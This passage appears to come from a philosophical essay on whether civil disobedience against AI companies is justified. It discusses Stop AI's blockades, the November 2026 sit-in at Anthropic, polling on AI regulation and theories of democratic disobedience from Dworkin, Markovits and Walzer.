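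The objection that civil disobedience disrespects democratic decision-making applies even to people with good intentions. In *Democratic Disobedience*, the legal scholar Daniel Markovits (2005) writes that political disobedience in a democracy carries "a taint of autocracy", and that even benevolent people can overstep their authority.

A protester can reply that no majority may let companies gamble with people's lives, but that argument depends on how large the risk is, which is disputed. If she acts as though the dispute were settled, she again gives her own judgement more weight than other people's. But Singer thought that even a genuine majority decision could lose its claim to obedience in extreme circumstances, and he asked how closely real governments approach the democratic ideal. If they fall well short of it, she may not be rejecting a fair compromise.

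### Disobedience as a repair to democracy

Markovits argues that disobedience can sometimes make a democracy work better. He compares a country's decisions to a person's plans. Someone who has decided to eat out stops thinking about the cost, because she would never get anything done if she kept reopening every decision. But she may stick to a plan that no longer makes sense, and then a shock, such as seeing a very expensive dining room, can help her reconsider.

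Democracies also need institutions that prevent settled questions from being reopened. Sometimes these institutions keep a question closed even though a new debate would change the result, and organised interests can exploit them. For many years, Southern Democrats used their dominance of a powerful committee in the House of Representatives to prevent civil rights bills from reaching a vote.

Markovits calls such a failure a democratic deficit and distinguishes it from a political defeat, which doesn't justify breaking the law. In a typical deficit, a policy has significant public support, but no major party adopts it, the mainstream press ignores it and lawful protest makes no difference. Protesters may then break the law to make the country reconsider, but not to force a particular decision. Their justification ends once the country has reconsidered, even if it keeps the old policy.

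One of Markovits's examples is the Vietnam War. In a March 1967 Gallup poll, 65% of people did not believe that the government was telling the public all it should know about the war. Markovits thinks that people could justifiably resist the draft, whether or not the war was immoral, because the country had never properly debated it.

A juror could test whether an AI protester can use this argument by asking what she would do if Congress debated a ban on superintelligence at length and then rejected it. If she would go straight back to protesting at the company, she isn't trying to repair democracy. She believes Congress had no right to reject the ban, so she has to rely on the argument about rights and on her evidence of the danger.

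William Smith's *Civil Disobedience and Deliberative Democracy* (2013) defends some disobedience against what Smith calls "deliberative inertia". An essay in The New Polis explains his view that civil disobedience can publicise urgent matters of common concern that public debate has ignored. The essay applies this to Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about secret American surveillance. Citizens could hardly debate programmes they had never heard of. An AI protester might make the same argument about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside companies and which most voters have probably never discussed.

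But people can ignore an idea because they have considered it and found it unconvincing. Newspapers give little space to people who think the Earth is flat, for example, and this doesn't make a country less democratic. A protester who relies on Smith's argument should be able to show that her concern is serious and that it has not had a hearing. The expert surveys and the companies' own warnings are enough to show that it is serious.

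### People who have no vote

Foreigners, children and future generations cannot vote in American elections. This weakens the claim that a protester who obeys American law treats everyone as an equal.

However, foreigners' lack of a vote doesn't give the protester authority to speak for them. Nobody in Lagos elected Stop AI, and a mother there who can't find a doctor for her son may want better AI as soon as possible. Their lack of a vote is a good reason to demand international negotiations, but a weaker reason to impose one group's preferred answer.

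The philosopher Francisco García Gibson makes a similar criticism of climate activists in *Undemocratic Climate Protests* (2021). He argues that protests that coerce governments, businesses or citizens are sometimes undemocratic, although other philosophers have tried to describe them as democratic. Such protests don't always improve public deliberation, and they give protesters a kind of control over official decisions that some of the people affected lack. A Bangladeshi farmer whose fields are flooding, for example, can't block a road in Westminster as a Londoner can.

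García Gibson argues that an undemocratic protest against climate change may still be permissible, because climate change so seriously threatens basic rights around the world. Human extinction would be an even greater violation of those rights. But his argument depends on the threat being real, and people dispute how large the threat from AI is. Someone could therefore accept undemocratic protests against climate change but reject similar protests against AI until the evidence improves.

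### Defects in American AI policy

American AI policy has several of the defects that these philosophers describe, including the political influence of companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that the AI industry had financed a huge campaign fund, which supported the White House's side in the dispute over data centres.

Politicians have also been slow to take up popular positions. In a poll published by Demand Progress, a campaign group, 70% of Democratic voters and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose an attempt by President Trump and his allies in Congress to stop states from passing or enforcing AI laws. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, avoided taking a position.

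The companies' secrecy and speed make democratic control even harder. Voters have no say in when a company trains a more powerful model, and legislators depend heavily on the company to tell them what the model can do. By the time legislators have written a rule, the technology may have changed. Congress also never decided to permit superintelligence, which makes this case different from Markovits's main concern, old decisions that a country fails to revisit.

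However, restricting AI development is now on the political agenda. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

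Other politicians have been more cautious. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the subject of a pause. Candidates of both parties in the November elections were quicker to support a pause on data centres.

The argument that disobedience is needed to get a hearing was therefore much stronger in October 2024, when Stop AI announced its first sit-in and Congress had no such bill to consider. By December 2026, the argument supports, at most, protests that demand a proper debate and a vote. The companies' political spending doesn't change this by itself, since local campaigners have defeated the industry over many data centres.

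### What Americans tell pollsters

Some protesters believe the public is already on their side. When Stop AI announced its sit-in, it cited a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence, and accused OpenAI and the government of disregarding the will of the people.

Newer polls also find widespread concern. Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report almost the same result from a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre. The two polls were about eight months apart. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found strong support for regulation.

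Two other organisations asked about bans. The firm Data for Progress polled people on Sanders and Casar's proposal, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had people choose between pairs of policies. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should advanced AI be developed? | Nearly three-quarters support slow, heavily regulated development |
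| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Same poll | Same | A ban until research proves such systems safe, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
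| Same poll | Same | Should companies have to show they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

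Support for a ban depends on the alternative the pollster offers. Most people support a ban if there is no other option or the alternative is no regulation, but they prefer safety standards when those are offered. The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern with local data centres. Support for banning them was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative included safeguards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

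These results give the protesters one strong argument, because Congress has left frontier development almost unregulated, the option voters like least. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 8% preferred no regulation to mandatory standards. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

But this isn't a mandate for Stop AI's demands. The group wants to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, while many of the 82% in the table might be happy for companies to build it once they can control it. People also worry about AI for different reasons. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Voters also disagree about who should make the rules. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state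 governments and 24% Congress.

Answering a poll also takes little thought and doesn't commit anyone to anything. Voters might change their minds after hearing about a ban's downsides, and legislators have to weigh AI against everything else voters want.

Majority support is an even weaker justification for breaking the law. People can want a law without wanting anyone to block a door to get it. A majority also needs civil disobedience less than a minority does, because it can vote its opponents out. As Markovits says, majority support for a change doesn't prove that democracy has failed. The protesters would also have to show that something is preventing the majority's view from getting a fair hearing.

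### Would the protester accept it from her opponents?

Randle insisted that campaigners must grant their opponents the same right to disobey. If he is right, a protester can test her own justification by imagining equally sincere opponents doing what she plans to do. For example, if she thinks it is acceptable to block the door of an AI company's headquarters for three hours, openly and without violence, and then wait for the police, she can ask whether she would accept the same blockade from them.

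Suppose that Congress has paused AI development, and a man whose daughter has an incurable disease believes that AI would soon have found a cure. He blocks the new regulator's door for three hours. The anti-AI protester can't object merely that he is wrong about AI, since he would say the same about her. Informed people disagree about how soon AI will produce such cures, as they do about the risk of extinction. If he has made an honest effort to understand the evidence and can't get a hearing, she should tolerate his sit-in as much as she expects others to tolerate hers.

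Anti-vaccine protesters who block a vaccine manufacturer's headquarters are in a weaker position, because researchers have studied the common vaccines in enormous numbers of people and found that their benefits far outweigh their risks. The AI protester can consistently say that these protesters lack good enough evidence, provided she holds herself to the same standard. She may fail it too if she claims that extinction is 99% certain.

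Abortion is a harder comparison because people who agree on all the medical facts still disagree about whether a fetus has a right to life. The protester can reasonably object to a blockade of a clinic, where a delay could harm a patient who needs urgent care. But a three-hour blockade of the headquarters of a company that makes abortion pills would be closer to her own act. If she would want the police to treat those protesters more harshly than they treat her, she needs a reason other than her opinion of abortion.

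One possible reason is that opponents of abortion have already had a hearing. Markovits discusses *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling in which the Supreme Court took the basic question of abortion out of ordinary politics. Some opponents broke the law to try to put it back, and his theory gives them a democratic argument, though he doesn't say that they were justified overall. That democratic argument has lost most of its force since the Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, because legislators and voters have now fought over abortion in many states. The AI protesters' argument would lose its force in the same way if Congress seriously debated superintelligence and voted on a ban.

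A protester who intends to keep coming back until the company gives in has a much harder time passing the test. If everyone with a sincere fear did that, the result would depend on which side had more people willing to go to jail. The country could end up with no frontier AI companies, no AI regulator, no vaccines and no abortion pills, regardless of what its voters wanted.

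## Does a blockade persuade or coerce?

Someone who sits in a company's doorway may want people to listen to her, or she may want to stop the company's work until it gives in. Most philosophers find it easier to defend a protester who only wants a hearing, because she leaves the decision to others. But many blockades serve both aims, and protesters don't always say which matters more.

### Dworkin's two strategies

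Dworkin sorted lawbreakers by their strategy as well as by the kind of conviction they act on. He distinguished persuasive strategies, which try to make the majority listen to the protester's arguments and change its mind, from non-persuasive ones, which try to make a policy so burdensome that the majority drops it while still believing in it. He described the non-persuasive aim as "to increase the cost of pursuing the program the majority still favors" (quoted in Krahn 2025, *Democracy, Disobedience, and Accountability*). For example, people who lie down in front of a lorry carrying missiles may hope to persuade the majority by getting newspapers to report their reasons, or they may hope that the government will tire of paying for the police.

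Persuasive disobedience is fairly easy to reconcile with majority rule, because the protesters accept that the majority should decide once it has heard them. People who use non-persuasive means can't offer this defence. Dworkin still thought such means could be right against a serious injustice, but only if ordinary politics offered no realistic hope of ending it soon and persuasive disobedience was unlikely to work. The pressure also had to be non-violent, have a reasonable chance of success and be unlikely to backfire.

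He could not find a similar justification when the dispute is only about policy, because majority rule is supposed to settle such questions. He regarded forcing the majority to give way on them as a form of blackmail.

If the risk from AI is substantial, the protests are about justice, so Dworkin's conditions apply. A coercive blockade in December 2026 would be hard to justify under them, because a new Congress that may regulate AI is about to convene and no blockade has come close to stopping the dangerous work. A juror who thinks the risk is tiny would see the protests as a dispute about policy, where coercion is even harder to defend on Dworkin's view.

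However, his description of the majority doesn't fit AI perfectly. Most Americans think AI is advancing too fast, so a group that raises Anthropic's costs isn't clearly hindering a programme the majority favours, though the polls are not a mandate for the group's actions either.

### The case for some coercion

Other philosophers think Dworkin and Rawls expected too much from argument. Aitchison (2018), in *Domination and Disobedience*, defends coercive protest against some forms of political domination, even in democracies. By domination he means power that the people subject to it can't control. He defends coercion only when the domination is intense enough to threaten people's basic interests or life chances, and so entrenched that unequal power stops good arguments from having their normal effect.

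Aitchison gives climate change as an example. Campaigners won the public argument for cutting emissions long ago, he says, but governments have not made the necessary changes, largely because fossil fuel companies have so much influence over them. Because powerful people can agree to discuss a problem and then carry on as before, Aitchison disagrees with Smith, who thinks protesters should step back once they have put a neglected issue on the agenda.

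Aitchison defends coercion by people who lack an effective political voice, such as undocumented migrants. He also defends what he calls remedial coercion, which counteracts the influence of rich companies and donors on politics. Protesters may aim this coercion directly at a company, as environmental activists did when they occupied sacred land in North Dakota to stop an oil pipeline.

Most AI protesters in San Francisco can vote, so they would have to rely on the remedial argument. Extinction would threaten people's basic interests, but the local victories over data centres and the change of control in Congress make it less clear that the industry's power is entrenched. The protesters would have a much stronger case if pressure from the companies led Congress to abandon strict rules that the public supported.

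Activists would still need to justify coercive tactics. The political theorist John Medearis argues that coercion is so common in politics that movements need no special justification for it. Aitchison replies that movements which took this view couldn't consistently object when corporations used their own power to get their way. He also worries that a movement can become a source of arbitrary power, so he wants democratic constraints on its tactics. This is a serious worry about a small group like Stop AI, whose members answer to nobody outside it.

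### How one act can do both

Aitchison defines coercion as interfering with someone's choices to make her do what she otherwise would not, which can be done without violence. The interference must significantly affect her interests, so singing at her in an irritating voice doesn't count. He thinks blocking a road for an hour is an inconvenience, but blocking it for a week is coercive.

He also distinguishes force, which removes an option, from deterrence, which makes it less attractive. Protesters who fill a doorway use force, if only briefly, against an employee who can't get past them. But they can at most deter the company, because its directors can accept the lost hours and carry on. The blockade may therefore put almost no pressure on the people who decide whether to train the next model.

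Most protests combine pressure with a message. Even a peaceful march closes roads, and rioters often chant slogans. Martin Luther King Jr., whom Krahn quotes, thought ethical appeals must be "undergirded by some form of constructive coercive power". Markovits and Smith tried to separate the two by arguing that protesters may force a debate but not its result. Krahn doubts that this works in practice, since activists who force a debate usually want a particular result.

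Krahn argues instead that a burden can be part of the message. He calls this "reproof". If volunteers are cleaning a park and one of them drops a chocolate wrapper, another may say "Don't do that!" in a shocked voice. Her disapproval is unpleasant and comes without an argument, but she wants him to see that littering is wrong, not just to avoid her disapproval. If he waits until she turns round and then drops the wrapper anyway, she has failed.

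A sit-in at an AI company could work in the same way. The protesters interrupt an ordinary working day to tell employees that they shouldn't treat their work as ordinary. The sit-in succeeds if some employees start to question the work rather than just using another entrance. Krahn accepts that a burden might be so heavy that it leaves people no realistic choice, and blocking a door for months could impose such a burden. He also points out that reproof can be unjustified, for example if it is disproportionate or aimed at the wrong people.

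A blockade meant as reproof can burden people without being an attempt to coerce them. But any protester can claim afterwards that she only meant to reprove, so an observer should compare what she says with what she does. Protesters also give mixed accounts of their aims. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes a defence of Stop AI's blockades that gives both a communicative reason, that they had "gotten attention around the world", and an obstructive one, that the group had a right "to stop an imminent threat to our lives".

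### Two protests in 2026

The occupation in Washington on 10 August lasted about as long as the blockade in San Francisco on 19 November, but the protesters used the buildings differently. The table's details come from Wilkins for Washington, and from Pho and Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) for San Francisco.

| | OpenAI, Washington | Anthropic, San Francisco |
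|---|---|---|
| Protesters | Over 30 students, in an action organised by the climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT | Over 100 people, dozens of them in the doorway |
| Demand | Politicians should "Dump Big Tech" | A ban on recursive self-improvement, and rules for the whole industry |
| Duration | Two hours | About two and a half hours, from noon |
| Effect on people inside | A crowd, signs and a huge banner in the lobby | Front doors blocked |
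| Conduct towards police | Stayed until police cleared the lobby and arrested 13 for unlawful entry | Refused security guards' requests to leave; police arrested four and dragged one of them away |
| What followed | Police took the 13 to three stations | Police said the four would get tickets and court dates; officers guarded the door while others kept protesting |

The Washington students occupied the lobby of the Gallup Building, which houses OpenAI's lobbying office. Their banner read "Stop Stealing Our Future", and some of their signs accused OpenAI of buying a senator. One organiser, Raya Gupta, told Wilkins that her generation had no guarantee of jobs, clean drinking water or elections that technology companies hadn't bought. She didn't mention extinction, so the students can't use a justification that depends on it.

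The students' protest was mainly communicative. They wanted politicians to stop siding with technology companies, and a lobbying office is an obvious place to say so. Keeping lobbyists from their desks for another day would have added little to the message. The students entered without permission and imposed on people who had to walk through the lobby, but this was closer to inconvenience than to coercion.

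A juror could still ask whether the occupiers needed to break the law to get attention. Four days later, protesters in "AI agent" vests walked into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) reports that their protest drew national attention. A two-hour occupation shows more determination than a song, but it also needs a stronger justification.

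The San Francisco blockade is harder to classify. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who was blocking the entrance, said of Anthropic's work that "we have to stop it" and called the building a crime scene, Focal News reported. Her language suggests that she meant to obstruct the work. But Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety non-profit Palisade Research, said the next step was for governments to forbid technology that its own makers call dangerous. Blocking Anthropic's door puts no direct pressure on a government, so it could serve his demand only by drawing attention.

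The timing also suggests that the protesters wanted attention. Anthropic's shares began trading that day in the largest public offering in history, and reporters were already writing about the company. AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) carried news of the protest well beyond San Francisco. The blockade couldn't stop the trading, which took place on an exchange in New York, and it disrupted little of Anthropic's work. It lasted two and a half hours, about 0.1% of a 2,000-hour working year, and many employees can work from home. A company that considered only the lost work would have no reason to change its plans.

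The blockaders put hardly any coercive pressure on Anthropic, whatever they hoped for, but they did briefly force employees to stay out or find another way in.

### Stop AI's plan to keep coming back

Stop AI described a much more obstructive strategy in October 2024. Its members planned to block OpenAI's gate, go to jail, and return after their release, repeating this until a court kept them in custody to await trial. They would then plead necessity, and if they won, they hoped to be free to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances "until they stop causing increasing harms". The group went further in its press release, where it looked forward to blocking AI offices and data centres to its members' "heart's content".

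A group with this plan doesn't intend to stop once people have heard its message. The protesters would still come back even if OpenAI debated them in public, answered every question and persuaded most voters that its work was safe. They would be trying to make the company give in, even if they also hoped to persuade people. Smith, whom Krahn quotes, thought "ongoing or recurring blockages" could only be an attempt to raise the cost of a decision to prevent it.

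Smith's test is a little too strict, because repetition alone doesn't prove that protesters want to coerce. King's campaigns also held repeated protests, partly because newspapers and politicians soon forget a single one. Stop AI similarly hoped its arrests would encourage other people to speak out. One of its organisers admitted that a small group could be a thorn in OpenAI's side but that stopping AI would require many communities to act together. But Stop AI's plan was coercive, because its members meant to continue until OpenAI changed its behaviour.

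The planned legal defence may have encouraged Stop AI to describe its blockades as obstructive. A defendant who pleads necessity can hardly tell a jury that she blocked the door only to get news coverage. But if she says the blockade was meant to stop the danger, she invites the objection that she was trying to impose her decision on everyone else.

Stop AI had too few members to carry out its threat, which limited the harm it could do but also weakened the case for trying. Dworkin would allow coercion against an injustice only if it had a reasonable chance of success, and a few people whom the police can remove in an afternoon have almost no chance of closing a company. They would do better to protest briefly and demand a hearing, which they might get.

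### How an observer can tell

One way to judge whether a blockade persuades or coerces is to see whether it ends once the protesters have delivered their message. When Stop AI members chained OpenAI's doors in February 2025, police told them they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, and they refused, according to the San Francisco District Attorney. The refusal suggests that they wanted to keep the doors shut, but it isn't conclusive, because the place can be part of the message. Black students who sat at whites-only lunch counters were claiming a right to eat there, and couldn't have made the same point from the pavement. AI protesters don't claim a right to enter OpenAI's offices, so they have less reason to insist on the doorway. They can reply that staying there shows how serious they are, but that explains a blockade of an hour or two better than one that lasts a week.

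Another sign of whether protesters mean to persuade or coerce is how much they care about the length of the blockade. A protester who wants attention should be just as happy with ten minutes in the doorway if the news coverage is the same. One who wants to stop the work will care how many people she kept out, and will be disappointed if they all worked from home. She is also more likely to block the back door, where there are no cameras.

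Protesters' demands can help show whether a blockade is meant to persuade or coerce. If protesters at Anthropic's door are asking Congress for a law, the company's lost hours do little to make Congress agree, so they are probably trying to get attention. If they tell Anthropic that they will keep returning until it stops its research, they are using those lost hours as a threat. The demand can mislead, though, because a protester may address Congress while hoping to paralyse the company, and an appeal to the company may be sincere. What protesters would do after a refusal is more revealing. If Anthropic's directors listened to the protesters for an hour and still said no, those who had come only to persuade the directors would have no further reason to block the door.

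## May the target be a private company?

The protesters who blocked Anthropic's doors in November 2026 were breaking the law, though the company was apparently acting legally. Standard theories of civil disobedience don't fit this situation well. Rawls was writing about disobedience to "legitimately established democratic authority", and Anthropic's board is not such an authority. Protesters therefore have to explain why they are targeting a company instead of Congress.

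### Direct and indirect disobedience

Civil disobedience is direct when protesters break the law they object to, as Rosa Parks did when she kept her seat on a segregated bus. AI protesters mostly disobey indirectly, by breaking trespass laws they don't object to. They have little choice, because they object to the lack of a law, not to an existing law they could break.

The legal philosopher Leslie Green points out in *Globalization, Disobedience, and the Rule of Law* that justified civil disobedience doesn't always break the laws it protests against. If it had to, people could use it to protest a bad law but not the absence of a law. Green was discussing the movement against economic globalisation, which grew partly out of despair about whether states could still regulate the world economy. Many AI protesters similarly doubt that states can regulate AI.

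### Walzer and the General Motors strikes

The American political theorist Michael Walzer defended some disobedience against companies in "Civil Disobedience and Corporate Authority" (1969). He thought large corporations were a kind of private government. Their managers make rules and punish people who break them, with the police to back them up, but the people under those rules didn't elect them. If citizens owe obedience to a democratic state because they have a say in it, they don't owe the same obedience to a company that gives them none. Walzer compared workers who defy such a company to people who resist an authoritarian state, although the workers needn't challenge the democratic state they live in.

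His main example was the strike at General Motors in Flint, Michigan. On 30 December 1936 members of a young union, the United Automobile Workers, stopped work and refused to leave their factory. Congress had guaranteed workers the right to organise in 1935, but GM would not bargain with the union and paid spies to report on its members. By staying inside, the strikers kept the company from replacing them. A judge ordered them out, but the union discovered that he owned more than $200,000 of GM shares, and the strikers ignored him. Three weeks into the strike, The New Republic's *The Sit-Down* (1937) reported that the occupation was the only issue keeping the two sides from meeting. After 44 days GM agreed to bargain.

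The strikers fought police who tried to remove them, so they don't fit Rawls's definition of civil disobedience. Walzer wanted a looser definition that would cover mild coercion and limited resistance to police. *More on Civil Disobedience*, a response to him in Dissent, called this justified. Walzer still expected strikers to meet conditions. *From Labor Sit-Downs to Civil Rights Sit-Ins* (Scheuerman 2024) identifies five, and the table applies them to both the strikers and AI protesters.

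| Walzer's condition | GM strikers | Outsiders blocking an AI company's door |
|---|---|---|
| The company's rule is oppressive | Managers spied on union members and could fire them | The company gives them no orders, so they have to point to the danger it imposes |
| The protesters' aims are democratic | They wanted a union to represent them | Met if they want a public decision, but not if they would reject any decision except their own |
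| They have exhausted formal channels | GM refused to bargain despite the law | They can still vote, lobby and sue |
| They keep coercion to a minimum | Their violence was mostly defensive | Met by a short, peaceful blockade |
| They are willing to negotiate | They repeatedly offered to | Depends on the group, and hard to meet if it demands a permanent halt |

Outsiders don't clearly meet the first condition, because Anthropic can't fire them or cut their pay. But nobody can escape a risk of human extinction, whereas a GM worker could quit his job, even if he would have struggled to find another in the Depression. If private power is objectionable because people are subject to it without having a say, outsiders have a serious complaint too.

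Protesters against AI companies have the most difficulty meeting the third condition. GM's workers had no vote in the company, which was denying them a right that Congress had already granted. American protesters can vote for members of Congress, which could regulate Anthropic, and they are asking for a rule that doesn't exist yet. Walzer's argument therefore supports disobedience by an AI company's employees better than disobedience by outsiders. It also gives outsiders a better reason to demand public control of the company than to demand that it obey them, since they are unelected too.

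### The lunch-counter sit-ins

On 1 February 1960, four black students asked for service at a whites-only Woolworth's lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. About 7,000 people joined the sit-ins that followed in more than 100 places across the South. The protesters were outsiders too, since they wanted to be customers and did not work for the stores. Some disobeyed directly, by breaking local laws that required segregation. Where owners chose to segregate, protesters could break only other laws, such as the one against trespass.

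Segregationists replied that the sit-ins attacked private property. They cited a 1939 case in which the Supreme Court had condemned a sit-down strike at the company Fansteel as an illegal seizure of buildings. The Court had allowed Fansteel not to rehire the strikers, even though the company had broken labour law itself. According to Scheuerman, the students' lawyers answered that a sit-in was a form of speech, and that an owner's discrimination stopped being purely private once police and courts enforced it. The Supreme Court sided with many of the protesters on narrow grounds, but never ruled that private owners in general could not discriminate. In the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Congress banned discrimination by businesses that serve the public.

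The lunch-counter sit-ins show that people can justifiably confront a private business while also seeking a public law. But the students had advantages that AI protesters lack. They could appeal to the Constitution's promise of equal protection, and the injustice took place at the counter, where the owner could end it by serving them. The lunch counters were also open to the public, unlike an AI company's office.

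### Reasons to choose the company, and reasons not to

One reason to protest at an AI company is that the company decides whether to develop its models. Anthropic, not the government, trains Anthropic's models, and it could stop tomorrow without anyone's permission. Similarly, people who live beside a smoky factory naturally complain to the factory as well as to the council.

The decision also affects everyone. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for a protest on 20 October 2026, demands that the people determine the future of AI, "not big tech CEOs". This is a good argument for public control of the companies, but it doesn't show that a few protesters may exercise that control on the public's behalf.

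Companies also influence the rules that govern them. A company that funds campaigns to block regulation can't fairly tell protesters to take their complaint to the legislature. Raemon's complaint that Anthropic promotes rules that are much too weak is less serious, because a company may sincerely believe that moderate rules are best.

The company can object that its conduct is legal, and that no group should punish lawful conduct merely because the group dislikes it. However, discrimination at lunch counters was also legal in much of the South. The state may not punish legal conduct, but people may still protest against it. The protester does have more to prove when the conduct is legal, since she can't point to a broken rule and must show that the conduct is gravely wrong.

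The company also has property rights, including the right to decide who enters its offices. How much these rights matter depends on what protesters deprive the company of. The GM strikers occupied a factory for more than six weeks, while people who block a door for two hours deprive the owner of very little. Damaging the building needs a separate defence.

### "If we stop, others won't"

AI companies can also reply that if one of them stopped, its competitors would carry on, so only governments can solve the problem. Woolworth's could not have made this argument as easily.

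Suppose five companies are trying to build superintelligence. The most careful has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of the others has a 3% chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.97⁴) ≈ 12.4%

Protesters then persuade the careful company to stop. The result depends on how its competitors react:

- If they carry on as before, the total risk falls to 11.5%.
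- If they become less careful, perhaps because nobody is setting them a good example, and each now has a 3.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total rises to 13.3%.
- If they slow down because they have one rival fewer to beat, and each chance falls to 2.5%, the total falls to 9.6%.

In this example, halting Anthropic matters more for its effect on the other companies than for the risk it removes directly. Anthropic's defenders expect the others to be worse without it. Raemon believes that Anthropic is making them worse now, and that OpenAI would be less committed to recursive self-improvement if Anthropic were less committed to it. Nobody can be confident which view is right. The reply is also much weaker if the target is more reckless than its rivals, since stopping it would remove more of the risk.

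The competition argument is about whether a halt would help, and it doesn't show that the company is acting rightly. A man who sells stolen phones can't excuse himself by saying that his customers would buy them from someone else. All five companies could also make the same argument, and all five would then continue even if each preferred that everyone stop.

A demand that one company halt alone is therefore the hardest to defend. It may still be reasonable if the company is far ahead or unusually careless, or if its halt would push governments to act. But a protester who makes this demand should be able to say what she expects the company's competitors to do.

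Asking for a conditional promise is easier to defend. The protester asks the company to commit publicly to stopping if its main competitors also stop, as Trazzi asked Google DeepMind to do during his hunger strike. A company that says competition is its only reason for continuing has little ground to refuse. But a company could choose a condition it knows nobody will meet, so the promise should specify which competitors must stop, what work would end, and how outsiders could check. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, so the companies might also need the government's help to stop together.

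The sit-ins set a precedent by targeting private stores, whose owners worried that white customers would go elsewhere if they desegregated alone. In Nashville, after months of sit-ins and a boycott, six downtown stores began serving black customers on the same day in May 1960, so none of them had to go first. Four years later, the Civil Rights Act required their competitors across the country to desegregate too. But store owners could see at once whether a rival was keeping its word, which is much harder with AI research.

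The demand that a company support a treaty holds up best against the competition argument, because a treaty would bind companies in China as well as in California. If only governments can stop the race, a company that fears the result has a strong reason to ask them to stop it. Protesters can fairly demand that the company endorse a treaty and stop funding politicians who oppose one. But the company can't sign a treaty itself, so blocking its doors until one exists would punish it for other people's decisions.

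Protesters can also avoid singling out one company. In July 2026, hundreds of people met outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*).

### To whom does Anthropic answer?

Anthropic is now a public company, but people who buy its shares get almost no control over it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes who does:

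- **Public shareholders** have at most 49.9% of the vote, however many shares they own. The company's filing warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome".
- **The seven co-founders** control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. If most of them can't agree, it follows the public's votes.
- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust**, a group of up to five trustees, has another single share, which lets it elect a majority of the board.

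The trustees own no part of Anthropic and don't share in its profits, according to Anthropic. They choose their own successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the agreement governing the trust was not public in October 2026. Employees have a small role. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one seat and let employees vote on it.

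This structure makes it harder for Anthropic to blame its investors if it keeps developing AI. Its founders and trustees can outvote the investors, and because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors may legally put safety ahead of profit. Protesters who hope to frighten investors are therefore putting pressure on people with very little say in what the company does.

But the same structure gives the public no say in the company. Trustees without a financial stake may judge the danger more honestly than investors, yet nobody outside the company can remove them if they judge it badly. In this respect, Walzer's description of a private government fits Anthropic well, even if its governors are conscientious. The obvious remedy is a public regulator that can overrule them, so protesters have a reason to direct their demands at Congress even when they protest at Anthropic's offices.

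### When employees disobey

Technology workers have occupied their own employer's offices, though the best-known recent case was a protest about Israel rather than extinction. In August 2025 a group that wanted Microsoft to cut its ties with Israel held a sit-in in the office of the company's president, Brad Smith, and broadcast it live. Police arrested seven people. Microsoft fired the only two who still worked there, the software engineers Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli, for serious breaches of its policies, according to Ferra.ru's *Microsoft уволила двух сотрудников за «захват» офиса президента компании* (2025).

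A month later Microsoft cut off some cloud services to an Israeli military unit. Hossam Nasr, an organiser, called this "validation that direct action works" in KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). The sit-in may have helped, but Microsoft had already opened an investigation after newspaper reports that the Israeli military was using its technology for mass surveillance.

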